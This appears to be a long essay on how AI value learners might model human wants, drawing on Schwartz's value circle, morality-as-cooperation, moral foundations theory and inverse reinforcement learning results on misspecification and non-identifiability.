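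A designer can therefore compare Vietnam and Sweden on whether people who value tradition more also attend more religious services. But average scores are not enough to conclude that Vietnamese people value tradition more than Swedes do, because the averages partly reflect differences in how people answer questionnaires. A prior that gave each country its own average weights would encode those differences too.

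Less demanding tests give better results in smaller sets of countries. Cieciuch and colleagues analysed data from six European countries, Israel and New Zealand, collected with an earlier version of the portraits. A test requiring exact equality between countries had supported scalar invariance for ten of the nineteen values, and a test allowing small differences supported it for all nineteen. These societies are fairly similar, so the result does not carry over to the 49 groups. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reviewed 233 publications and found no personality or values questionnaire with full scalar invariance across cultures, though a 21-item version of Schwartz's portraits reached it in part. They caution against drawing conclusions about differences in average levels between cultures.

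Schwartz and Cieciuch consider metric invariance sufficient for comparing how different cultures rank their values. This seems somewhat generous, because if an awkward translation lowers scores on the tradition portraits in one country, tradition will drop in that country's ranking even if people there value it as much as people elsewhere. The broad pattern of high benevolence and low power is too consistent to be explained this way, but a difference of two or three places in a ranking may mean little.

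### Achievement and power in poorer countries

The values in the self-enhancement group (achievement, dominance and control of resources) were the hardest to tell apart. Schwartz and Cieciuch's model of these values met all three standards of fit in only 22 of the 49 groups, and the fit was worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs. Fit was better where human development was higher (r = 0.55 with one measure of fit). Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where life is insecure, people need to pursue their own interests to survive and have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest.

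The portraits may be part of the problem. The three for achievement describe having ambitions, being successful and having people recognise one's achievements, and the last of these often overlapped with dominance. Schwartz and Cieciuch obtained an acceptable model for every group by allowing for that group's overlaps. This is weaker support than a good fit at the first attempt, because adjusting a model after seeing where it fails almost always improves the fit. Even with two adjustments for all groups together, self-enhancement fell just short of metric invariance.

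Suppose a career assistant in Accra has separate features for success, wealth and authority, and its user says that all three matter equally to her. She may see them as one goal. Or she may want only a secure income for her family, in an economy where a senior post is the only dependable way to get it. These two interpretations lead to different advice if a well-paid job without authority comes up, and the assistant cannot tell which is right from how well a model fits questionnaire data.

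Some of the other scales also measure their values poorly. Answers to the three humility portraits were consistent enough in only four of the 49 cultural groups, and answers to the personal security portraits in 16. Schwartz summarized 90 samples that used the current questionnaire, and all nineteen values could be distinguished in 65% of them. The four broad groups of values are much safer to use, since their scales were reliable in all 49 cultural groups.

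### Whether centring creates the conflicts

Schwartz and Cieciuch drew their maps from centred scores, and centring makes values conflict as a matter of arithmetic. A person's centred scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value requires lower scores on others. Suppose there are k values whose scores vary equally across people (with variance σ²), and the average correlation between pairs is r̄. A sum that is always zero has no variance, so:

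kσ² + k(k − 1)r̄σ² = 0

r̄ = −1 / (k − 1)

With only two values, the correlation between them would be −1 whatever people answered. The average correlation is about −0.11 for ten values and −0.06 for nineteen. Even random answers would therefore seem to show weak trade-offs between values.

But random answers would give every pair of values roughly the same correlation, so they would not put stimulation opposite security, or tradition next to conformity. There are about three quadrillion ways to arrange nineteen values in a circle, and centring does not make the one Schwartz predicted more likely than the others. The roundness of the map is much weaker evidence than the order of the values, because equidistant points also tend to form a round shape when a computer fits them onto a flat map. Centring does not affect the tests of invariance, since Schwartz and Cieciuch ran them on uncentred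 ratings.

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared centred and uncentred scores in six samples, ranging from 69 British students to 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. The maps supported Schwartz's circle with or without centring, though centring made it rounder. This is good evidence that centring does not create the pattern.

Using uncentred ratings changes what "conflict" means. In the European survey, 98% of the correlations between the ten values were positive, and the lowest was −0.04. People who rated power highly did not, as a rule, rate universalism lower than others did. So if a woman wants a promotion, a value-learning system should not infer that she cares less about justice than most people do, because she may care just as much and still put the promotion first.

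Borg and Bardi also question whether researchers should discard a person's average rating. They suggest it partly reflects how much values guide that person's life. In the European survey, people with higher averages were more likely to say they had a sense of direction (r = 0.22), but someone who agrees with every portrait may agree with that statement too. Rudnev's review, *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, concludes that no single explanation of the average has been proved and that both centring and not centring can bias results. For a value learner, the average could matter when a value competes with something outside the list of values, such as convenience. For example, if two people both rank honesty first, perhaps only the one with the higher average will drive back to a shop to return extra change.

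### Students, missing societies and modest answers

Many respondents in this research are students. Of the 6,059 participants in Schwartz and colleagues' ten-country test of the nineteen values, 3,909 were university students. For the 49 groups, Schwartz and Cieciuch used whatever samples local researchers had recruited, and the average age was below 25 in 19 of them. Youth does not explain the worst mismatches, since the average age was 41.5 in the Ecuadorian sample and 32.1 in the Philippine one. In *Age and Personal Values*, Borg, Hertel and Hermann found in two representative surveys that the circle stayed largely the same with age, but older people put more weight on conservation and self-transcendence. A designer could reasonably use student samples to learn how values are structured, but not to estimate how much weight the wider population gives each value.

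The absence of small-scale societies is harder to make up for. Schwartz and Cieciuch's samples come from countries or from large regional and language groups within them, and none comes from a community of foragers or herders. Only two samples are African, from Ghana and South Africa, and both answered in English. If the values follow from requirements every human group has to meet, the circle should appear among foragers too. But the fit was weaker in less developed countries, so assuming that the circle would hold among foragers goes beyond the evidence.

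People may also understate how much they want power. It is less comfortable to tell a researcher that you are very much like someone who wants others to do what she says than that you are like someone who helps her friends. The portraits may reduce this discomfort by describing another person, and the answer scale has four degrees of similarity but only two of dissimilarity because people tend to think it desirable to call values important. Even with both features, people can still understate one particular value. Centring doesn't correct for this, since it removes a general tendency to agree but not a specific reluctance to admit wanting power.

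If everyone understated the wish for power by the same amount, the circle would not change, because a constant shift does not affect correlations. Only the ranking would be wrong, and a learner that relied on it would underestimate how hard people compete for promotions. If ambitious people understated the wish most, the correlations would be wrong too. Researchers cannot tell how large the understatement is from questionnaires alone, which is one reason to compare the answers with behavior when real money is at stake.

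### Dependability and security in China

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the current questionnaire to 9,590 people in China between June 2023 and May 2024. As predicted, openness was opposite conservation, and self-enhancement was opposite self-transcendence. But some of the nineteen values were in unexpected places. Dependability, which the theory places beside caring, was on the other side of the map, between self-enhancement and conservation. Personal and societal security were closer to universalism than predicted.

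Wang and colleagues attribute the position of dependability to the importance of trust in Confucian culture, where someone who wants success has to be trustworthy, and being reliable also means fulfilling the duties of one's role. They add that the Chinese sample in the 49-group study showed the same displacement. Their explanation is plausible, but responses to the three dependability portraits were rather inconsistent (their reliability was 0.55, where 1 is perfect), so the measure may account for part of the displacement.

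The pooled map of the 49 groups gives some support to the position of societal security. It lay closer to the centre than the other values because people who valued it also tended to value universalism. Schwartz and Cieciuch note that both express an interest in the welfare of society as a whole. A learner that treated a wish for public order as a sign of indifference to outsiders would often be wrong, perhaps more often in China.

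Societal security also came first in the Chinese ranking, ahead of caring for close others. The two kinds of power came last in every age group. Dependability ranked twelfth, although it was second in the typical group of the 49. The survey of social motives had put family care first in China, but it had no scale for the safety or stability of society, so its respondents could not have ranked societal security higher.

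Wang and colleagues attribute the result to patriotism and to the state's measures during the pandemic, but they tested neither explanation. Their sample is another reason for caution, because more than half of the participants who gave their age were between 11 and 17, and teachers handed out the forms in class, which may have encouraged answers that a school would approve of. In an earlier Chinese survey that they cite, following rules ranked first and societal security fourth. The group aged 51 to 60 did not match the overall map on either axis, but it had only 91 people. As in the 49-group study, scalar invariance failed, this time between age groups, so the averages cannot show whether older Chinese people value security more than teenagers do.

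### The circle within one person

A correlation across people does not show that any one person feels a conflict between two values. People who value tradition highly may tend to give stimulation a low priority, but someone who lights a candle at a shrine every week may also spend her holidays climbing cliffs. A value learner usually serves one person at a time, so it matters whether the circle describes that person.

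In *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, Borg, Bardi and Schwartz examined whether the circle also describes individuals, using data from Britain, the United States and Iran. They used a method called unfolding, which places people and values on the same map, with each person closer to the values they consider more important. If the values form a circle on this map, someone near stimulation is also near self-direction and far from security. They found the circle in all five of their samples, which suggests that individuals tend to give similar ratings to neighbouring values and different ratings to opposite ones.

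Borg and Bardi found that unfolding uncentred ratings requires a third dimension, which mostly reflects how highly people rate values in general. The circle still lies almost flat within that space. But unfolding fits everyone to one shared map, so it can describe most people well and a few badly. A single questionnaire also doesn't record what happens when someone has to choose. Researchers could follow people over time instead. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, phones prompted participants seven times a day for a week to report what they had just been doing and how important various values had been to them at the time.

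The circle can still improve a learner's prior by letting evidence about one value inform its guesses about the others. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses it in a similar way to detect values in text. Suppose the learner scales each weight so that the average person is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and that two opposite values have a correlation of ρ. If the weights follow a normal distribution, then after learning that a person's weight on one value is w, the learner should expect:

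mean of the other weight = ρw

standard deviation of the other weight = √(1 − ρ²)

If ρ is −0.4 and the granddaughter's weight on stimulation is 1.5, the learner should expect her weight on tradition to be about −0.6. But the standard deviation of that estimate falls only from 1 to 0.92, so she could still be well above average on both. The candle she lights each week is much better evidence of how much she values tradition than her love of climbing is.

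## Moral rules predicted from theories of cooperation

The theory of morality-as-cooperation starts from evolution and derives its list of moral rules more strictly than Schwartz derived his values from the requirements of human survival. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, define morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation that recur in human social life. Game theory distinguishes several of these problems, so they expect several kinds of moral rule and name seven. A value learner could use the theory to predict which rules almost anyone is likely to approve of.

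### Seven problems of cooperation

Cooperation here means any interaction that can leave everyone involved better off. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes people help their relatives can spread if the benefit to those relatives is large enough compared with what the helpers lose. The theory therefore predicts that people will approve of helping family. People who work together gain from coordinating, so the theory also predicts approval of loyalty to the group and its conventions. People gain from exchanging favours too, but a cheat can accept a favour and return nothing, so the theory predicts approval of returning favours and of taking revenge on cheats.

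The other four rules concern disputes over food, territory or mates, in which the harm from a fight can outweigh the benefit of winning. Rivals can avoid fighting if they display their strength and the weaker one gives way, which predicts admiration for bravery and for deference. They can divide what they are competing for, often equally, as people do in many bargaining experiments. Or they can leave it with whoever had it first, which predicts respect for property.

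### Deriving respect for property

The rule about property follows from a version of the hawk–dove game, which Curry, in *Morality as Natural History*, lists alongside coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose two people want the same fig tree, which is worth 4 to either of them, and losing a fight costs 6. Two people who always fight each win half the time, so each averages (4 − 6)/2 = −1. A fighter takes the whole tree from someone who always yields, and two yielders share it. A person can also respect possession, which means fighting for the tree after arriving first and yielding after arriving second. If everyone arrives first half the time, the average payoffs to the person in each row are:

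| Strategy | Against a fighter | Against a yielder | Against someone who respects possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fight | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Always yield | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Respect possession | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |

If everyone yields, a fighter does better than the rest, so fighting spreads until yielding becomes the better choice. With only these two strategies, the group settles at two-thirds fighters, and the average payoff is about 0.67. But if everyone respects possession, each person averages 2, and anyone who switches to always fighting or always yielding does worse. If the tree is worth V and losing a fight reduces the loser's payoff by C, a person who switches to fighting averages (3V − C)/4 instead of V/2, so the rule is stable whenever C is greater than V. Curry and colleagues further claim that people regard stable solutions like this one as morally good.

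The game does not explain why the first to arrive should keep the tree, since a rule that always gave it to the latecomer would have the same payoffs and be just as stable. The payoffs also explain only why such a rule could evolve, not what the people who follow it want. A man who leaves his neighbour's bicycle alone is probably not considering what he could lose in a fight. A value-learning system that assumed he was would predict that he would take the bicycle once the neighbour became too frail to stop him.

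### Reading the records of 60 societies

Curry and colleagues tested the theory using ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies. They chose a standard sample of 60 societies from around the world, including foragers such as the Mbuti and herders such as the Maasai, whom Schwartz and Cieciuch's surveys did not reach. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

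The three researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Another coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. The two sets of codes agreed moderately well (0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement on fair division was only 0.14, mainly because the new coder had counted every kind of sharing as fair division. The coders discussed their differences until they agreed on every paragraph.

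This produced 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were positive. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk supported respect for property.

A society that considered any of the seven behaviours bad would have counted against the theory, and the coders found none. This is evidence for the theory, but the method made approval easy to find. The coders counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and words such as "brave" are already compliments. Under the theory, people can also condemn cooperation that undermines a larger form of cooperation, such as thieves loyally helping each other rob a bank. Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk exception as a case of one moral rule overriding another. Such exceptions are reasonable, but unless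 the theory specifies in advance which rule takes priority, it can accommodate almost any apparent counterexample.

The study also had no comparison group of behaviours. The researchers did not code the moral views about hard work, honesty and chastity in the same records. If every society praises hard work too, universal approval is not specific to the seven rules. In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom similarly argued that the theory must also show that people do not moralise things unrelated to cooperation. He objected that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of the dead.

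Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave the example of India's taboo on killing cows. Curry and colleagues replied that people might regard cows as family, as symbols of their group, as deserving gratitude, or as signs of wealth. Any of these could be right, but the theory did not predict which. A learner would need to know, because someone who sees a cow as family might refuse a good price that someone who sees it as a sign of wealth might accept.

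### Counting moral words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies, including the original 60. They listed words and phrases for each rule, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness, and had a computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They then used the earlier hand coding to estimate from the counts which rules each paragraph expressed.

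| Rule | Approving judgements in the 60 societies | Share of the 60 societies, coded by hand | Share of the 256 societies, estimated by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 78% | 80% |
| Helping the group | 127 | 73% | 90% |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 72% | 74% |
| Being brave | 101 | 53% | 81% |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 58% | 84% |
| Dividing fairly | 17 | 15% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% | 78% |

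The low figure for fair division does not mean that most societies reject it, because the ethnographers were not looking for these rules, and the coders found more of them in societies with more paragraphs of ethnography (r = 0.43). *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, warns that coded ethnographic databases have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples.

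The machine estimates are mostly too high. In the original 60 societies, the program found fair division in 58%, while the human coders found it in 15%. It identified 110 of the 138 paragraphs that the coders had marked for family, but wrongly marked another 469. It classified about 80% of paragraphs correctly for family, but a program that never marked any would have been right for 94%, because so few paragraphs concerned family. Alfano and colleagues argue that the errors were probably similar in the new societies, so the rules are probably about as common there. Even if they are, the new results don't test again whether societies approve of these behaviors, because the word count gives the same score to "helping your family is morally good" and "helping your family is morally bad".

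When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counterexamples. The !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. Among the Bedouin, stealing an enemy's cattle is a source of pride, and some Pashtun families encourage children to steal from other houses. Alfano and colleagues regard these as conflicts between rules rather than rejections of them. The examples of theft also show that "respect property" doesn't specify whose property the rule covers. A learner that applied it to everyone's property would conclude that a proud Bedouin raider was acting against his own values.

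### Moral foundations and the dispute over purity

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004, offers a rival list and also draws on evolutionary psychology. It originally proposed that cultures build their moralities on intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Tests of its first questionnaire had mixed results. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* found the five foundations in 30 societies, though some questions worked differently in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") ones. Another test, in 27 countries, found that scores were not comparable between countries.

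In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues wrote a 36-statement questionnaire and tested it on 3,902 people in 19 countries. They divided fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match contributions). The two were only weakly correlated, at 0.21 on average, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other for a shared payment. The player who had worked more thought a proportional split was fairer, while the other preferred an equal one. Both could sincerely tell an ethnographer that they believed in fairness, so a single feature for fairness would hide this difference.

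The six foundations appeared in all 19 countries, with a fit index of 0.896, where 1 is perfect. Average scores could be compared across countries for every foundation except purity, for which 40% of the baseline answers differed between countries, above the accepted limit of 25%. In the United States, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another, but in 16 of the 19 countries all six formed a single cluster. A learner should therefore not assume from American data that concern for suffering and respect for authority are largely separate.

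The two theories differ in which rules they list as well as how many. Moral foundations theory has no separate entries for family, reciprocity, bravery or property, while morality-as-cooperation has none for care or purity. Curry and colleagues consider care too general because it combines kindness to relatives, friends and strangers. They argue that disgust, the basis for purity, becomes a moral matter only when it helps to solve a problem of cooperation, such as preventing the spread of disease. Atari and colleagues object that purity is an important part of morality, especially outside the West.

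Including purity among moral values changes what a learner would predict. For example, a worshipper at the Orissa temples bathes before entering the courtyard. A learner that assumed only the seven cooperative rules would probably attribute this to deference or group loyalty, and might expect her to skip the bath when nobody else was there. If she cares about purity itself, she will bathe anyway. The new questionnaire might not describe her well either, because its best measures of purity are statements about chastity and virginity. Answers to a statement about treating the body as a temple were more closely tied to authority. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead looks for categories in traditional societies' own lists of forbidden acts.

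The omission of care matters when describing the anonymous giver. Curry and colleagues' coders found ample praise for sharing and generosity, but often could not assign it to a rule because they could not tell whether it concerned relatives, friends or people in general. The theory treats generosity partly as a display of status, like bravery, but an anonymous gift cannot display the giver's status. Care and Schwartz's universalism both describe the giver more directly.

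### Approved rules that conflict

A learner could reasonably use a separate feature for each of the seven rules, because the theory predicts that people's support for each rule varies independently. Curry and colleagues say that research with their own questionnaire, presented in *Mapping morality with a compass* (2019), supports this prediction. The ethnographic evidence also suggests that each feature's weight is usually positive, which favours one of the 128 possible combinations of positive and negative signs.

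Knowing only the signs of a person's weights does not determine what they will do when two rules conflict. *Morality as cooperation* gives the example of someone about to defend their country when their mother calls to say she is seriously ill. Suppose staying with her fully satisfies the family rule and leaving fully satisfies the group rule. With β = 1, a person with weights of 2 on family and 1 on group stays with probability 0.73. If the weights are swapped, the probability is 0.27. Both people approve of both rules, so evidence of approval cannot distinguish the two people.

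Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how strongly people held each rule or how they resolved conflicts between rules. Besides the Chuuk case, they found 18 examples of conflict, half of them between family and group. Their impression was that societies differed in whether they put family or group first, and in whether they demanded revenge or put solidarity first. People within one tradition can also disagree. The philosopher David Wong points out that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should do what is right rather than follow his father. An assistant advising a man whose father has stolen something would need to know which view the man holds, and he may not know that himself until the theft happens.

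Universal approval is also a poor guide to what a system should help people do. The coders counted revenge as reciprocity and avenging a relative's death as helping family. A learner that put a positive weight on reciprocity and helping family, without learning which forms its user accepts, could encourage a feud.

Much of what people want is not a moral matter. Wong asked whether the theory had room for autonomy and the beauty of ritual, and Curry and colleagues replied that people have many goals, only some of which are cooperative. A woman who plays the cello alone every evening neither keeps nor breaks any of the seven rules. A learner with only those rules as features could not learn that she prefers playing to watching television.

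## One set of choices read under two theories

A woman decides every so often whether to give away one unit of money, which would do one unit of good for a stranger. She puts a weight of 1 on her own money and 1.5 on strangers' welfare, and she does not care whether anyone hears about the gift. Giving therefore scores 0.5 above keeping. If she follows Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1, she gives 62% of the time, and when she can take a unit of money at nobody's expense, she takes it 73% of the time. Because we fix her weights in advance, we can see exactly where a learner with the wrong list of wants errs.

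### Two lists that leave out strangers

Suppose a learner is fitted to thousands of her decisions about gifts, and its only feature is her own money. It must explain why she gives more often than not using a single weight, w. A gift costs her one unit, so the learner solves −w = 0.5 and gets w = −0.5, which implies that she would like to have less money. It then predicts that she takes free money only 38% of the time.

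Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The effect of the missing feature moves to whichever listed feature changes along with it:

inferred weight = true weight + omitted weight × change in the omitted feature per unit of the listed one

Here that gives 1 + 1.5 × (−1) = −0.5. The formula is exact because all her gifts have the same terms, and it is roughly right when the terms vary. The more good her charity does with each unit of money, the more she appears to the learner to dislike money. If it did two units of good per unit of money, the inferred weight would be −2, and the learner would expect her to take free money 12% of the time.

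*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) derives a bias with the same product form for fundraising pitches that a recommender picks for each person. Someone who compares funding across people will credit a pitch's concrete wording with some of the effect of the preference that led the recommender to show it. The bias is zero only if the recommender does not sort people by that preference or the preference does not affect funding. For the woman, it would be zero only if she did not care about strangers, or if their welfare did not change with her money in the choices the learner saw.

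The missing variable can also be a fact about the person. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a user's expertise, which can affect both the answers the user sees and the ones they prefer. A system that doesn't record expertise may attribute its effect on preferences to the answers.

The woman would probably notice within a month if an assistant managed her finances with a weight of −0.5 on money. The assistant would let her refunds lapse and choose the more expensive of two identical phone contracts. It would also treat a donation the same as a bank fee of equal size, since both only cost her money.

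A learner with features for money and reputation makes a mistake that is much harder to notice. Suppose it has seen her take free money 73% of the time, so it correctly infers that her weight on money is 1, but every gift it has seen was public. It solves −1 + w = 0.5 and gives reputation a weight of 1.5. This fits the data perfectly and would still fit after any number of further public gifts.

| | Weights | Public gift | Private gift | Free money |
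|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman herself | Money 1, welfare 1.5 | 62% | 62% | 73% |
| Learner with money only | Money −0.5 | 62% | 62% | 38% |
| Learner with money and reputation | Money 1, reputation 1.5 | 62% | 27% | 73% |

An assistant that relied on the reputation learner would treat her private gifts as mistakes. It might cancel an anonymous standing order, or try to help by telling her colleagues about it. Suppose she can make a public gift that does one unit of good or, at the same cost, a private one that does two. The private gift scores 1.5 higher than the public one by her own weights, and she would choose it 82% of the time. The learner scores it 1.5 lower and predicts that she would choose it 18% of the time, so the assistant would make the public one.

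Her private decisions would reveal this, but testing the learner on more of her past gifts would not, because those were public too. Each private gift multiplies the odds that she cares about strangers rather than her reputation by about 2.3, and each private refusal roughly halves them. If she really cares about strangers, a learner starting at even odds would need about eleven private decisions, on average, to reach odds of twenty to one.

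Reductive evolutionary accounts lead to this error when they list status as a motive but not concern for strangers. A learner based on Byrnes's innate drives, which include rewards for sympathy and approval, could consider both explanations.

### How a pluralist list misreads people

Pluralist frameworks include concern for strangers, but they can mislead a learner in other ways. People tend to rank power near the bottom of Schwartz's values, so a prior based on those rankings would initially underweight status for anyone who wants it more than they endorse wanting it.

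Consider a man who decides whether to pay one unit extra for a watch that is both handsome and prestigious. He cares only about the prestige, with a weight of 1.5, so he buys such watches 62% of the time. After many purchases, the learner knows that his weights on beauty and prestige add up to 1.5, but the purchases don't show how to divide the total. The prior decides. If both weights have normal priors centred on zero, with standard deviations σ₁ for prestige and σ₂ for beauty, the learner's estimate for prestige is:

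1.5 × σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose the designer set σ₁ to 0.25, on the theory that status seldom matters much, and σ₂ to 1. The learner then estimates the weight on prestige at 0.09 and the weight on beauty at 1.41. It predicts that he would pay the extra unit for a handsome watch by an unknown maker 60% of the time, but the true figure is 27%. An assistant acting on that prediction could buy him a watch he probably wouldn't have chosen.

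This mirrors the reputation learner's error, except that the pluralist learner has the right feature and could recover, because choices between watches that differ only in prestige would gradually raise its estimate. But with a prior standard deviation of 0.25, the estimate would move slowly. One choice between two options carries at most a quarter of a unit of statistical information about a weight, so he would have to make at least 64 such choices before they outweighed the prior. With a standard deviation of 1, four might be enough.

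A pluralist might reply that a wish for prestige is a motive, not a value, and that an assistant should serve the values a person endorses. This person may well agree if asked. But the learner still needs to represent the motive, because otherwise it will attribute his choices to a love of design when they came from vanity.

Long lists also contain values that are hard to tell apart, such as benevolence and universalism. If the woman gives to a food bank in her own town, she feeds both neighbours she knows and people she has never met. Suppose she then moves away. If she gave to help her neighbours, she will probably want to keep supporting the old food bank, but if she gave to help hungry people in general, she may prefer one where the need is greater.

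The number of choices the learner needs depends on how closely the two values move together. If options typically differ by about one unit on each value, and r is the correlation between those differences, then after n choices the uncertainty about either weight is at least:

standard deviation ≥ 2 / √(n(1 − r²))

Reducing it to 0.5 takes at least 16 choices when r = 0 and 84 when r = 0.9. A person might take years to make 84 decisions about charity. The designer could merge the two values and learn one weight quickly, but then the assistant's model could not represent the question of which food bank she would want to support.

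A prior based on Schwartz's circle can also mislead a learner about values for which it has no direct evidence. Suppose the designer assumes a correlation of −0.5 between security and stimulation. A woman compares insurance policies, checks the locks at night and keeps six months' wages in the bank, so the learner puts her two standard deviations above average on security. It has no record of her choosing or refusing anything adventurous, but the assumed correlation still lowers its estimate of her weight on stimulation to one standard deviation below average.

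If the average person is indifferent between a week of climbing and a week on the beach, and one standard deviation is worth one unit of reward, the learner predicts that she picks climbing 27% of the time. That would be a reasonable prediction for a large group of such women if the correlation were right. But even then, about one in eight of them would be more adventurous than average, and some people save carefully to afford climbing. An assistant that suggested only beaches would rarely get the evidence that could correct it.

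The correlation itself may be wrong for this purpose. If it comes from centred scores, it describes only relative priorities, and Borg and Bardi found almost no negative correlations in uncentred European ratings. A learner that used such a correlation to estimate how much she wants adventure in absolute terms would lower its estimate because researchers had centred the scores.

### Telling wants from irrationality

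Private gifts would show the reputation learner's mistake, and a watch by an unknown maker would help the pluralist learner. But even a learner that knew what the woman would do in every situation could not rule out the backwards giver that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, or several other odd accounts of her. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person always does the same thing in the same situation, so in this example the woman always gives and always takes free money, as all the accounts below predict.

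| Account | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | More money (1) and better-off strangers (1.5) | Picks the option she likes most |
| Reversed | Less money (−1) and worse-off strangers (−1.5) | Picks the option she likes least |
| Empty | Nothing | Gives and takes money whatever she wants |
| Circular | To do exactly what she does | Picks the action she likes most at that moment |
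| Reversed circular | To avoid exactly what she does | Picks the action she likes least at that moment |

In the reversed account, a gift scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is worse than keeping the money, so she gives. The account also works in the probabilistic version of the example. With β = −1 and both weights negative, the choice model still gives 62% for gifts and 73% for free money, because the probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the weights. A designer who requires β to be positive rules this account out by assumption.

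Under the reversed account, an assistant should impoverish her and harm strangers. Under the empty one, nothing it does matters to her. Under the circular one, whatever she does is what she wanted, so if she mistypes the charity's account number, the assistant should let the money go to the wrong place. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does on a person's behalf, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible. The person's behaviour alone cannot rule out that reward function.

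Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any account that fits has to reproduce her behaviour, and running it takes only a short instruction, so no account can be much simpler than a bare description of the behaviour.
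2. The empty account and both circular ones add only a few instructions to that description, so they are about as simple as an account can be.
3. The sensible account contains more information, because it also specifies which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

They prove the second step for reasonable programming languages but only argue for the third, which seems to be the weakest part of the case, though they have good evidence for it. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to specify how much of each price she would pay reflected preference and how much reflected bias. We can't get those numbers from her behaviour, and people disagree about them. Researchers have found that Americans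 and Indians explain the same actions differently, and that individuals change their minds about which choices are rational.

Even if the third step fails, simplicity still cannot favour the sensible account over the reversed one.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. A theory of motivation could provide some of these. Neither evolutionary nor pluralist lists of motives include a wish to be poor or a wish for strangers in general to suffer, so a learner based on either would reject the reversed account of the giver. The two kinds of theory disagree about reputation and welfare, but they share most of the assumptions that make the problem solvable.

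*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that learners can also use the fact that people value some things as means to others. If someone values staying healthy, a learner can infer that they probably value a flu vaccination without having seen them get one. This could save a lot of observation, but it still relies on the assumption that people pursue their ends sensibly. A learner that had accepted the reversed account would use the same reasoning to infer what other harm she wanted.

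### Small errors in the model of choice

No designer would adopt the reversed account. A more realistic worry is that a learner with a nearly correct model of how people choose could still be badly wrong about what they want. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have worked out mathematically which errors in such a model are harmless, and the answer depends on how much of the reward function the learner needs to recover.

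*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice will still identify the best course of action if the person takes the best actions more often than any others and takes every action at least occasionally. Many kinds of imperfect people meet this condition. The guarantee applies only in the environment where the learner watched the person, and only to the best option. If the woman's favourite charity closes, the assistant needs to know how she ranks the rest. A learner using the Boltzmann model can still recover the full ranking if its β is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. A learner that assumes perfect choices can't tolerate any error in that assumption, even when it only has to identify the best option.

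A wrong β is harmless in this sense because it only changes the scale of the inferred weights. If the woman's true β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it infers weights of 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 1.5. Both pairs rank everything in the same order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about learners that choose which environments to observe people in.

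A wrong β stops being harmless once the learner has a prior. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a wrong β does not change the actions of a robot that picks the best-fitting weights, but can change those of a robot that averages over a prior. A learner that overestimates β treats every choice as stronger evidence than it is. The learner whose prior made admiration nine times as likely as care needed three anonymous gifts to favor care with β = 1, but would need only two with β = 2.

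*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how large the errors can get. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all courses of action identically. Skalse and Abate find that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small error about behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

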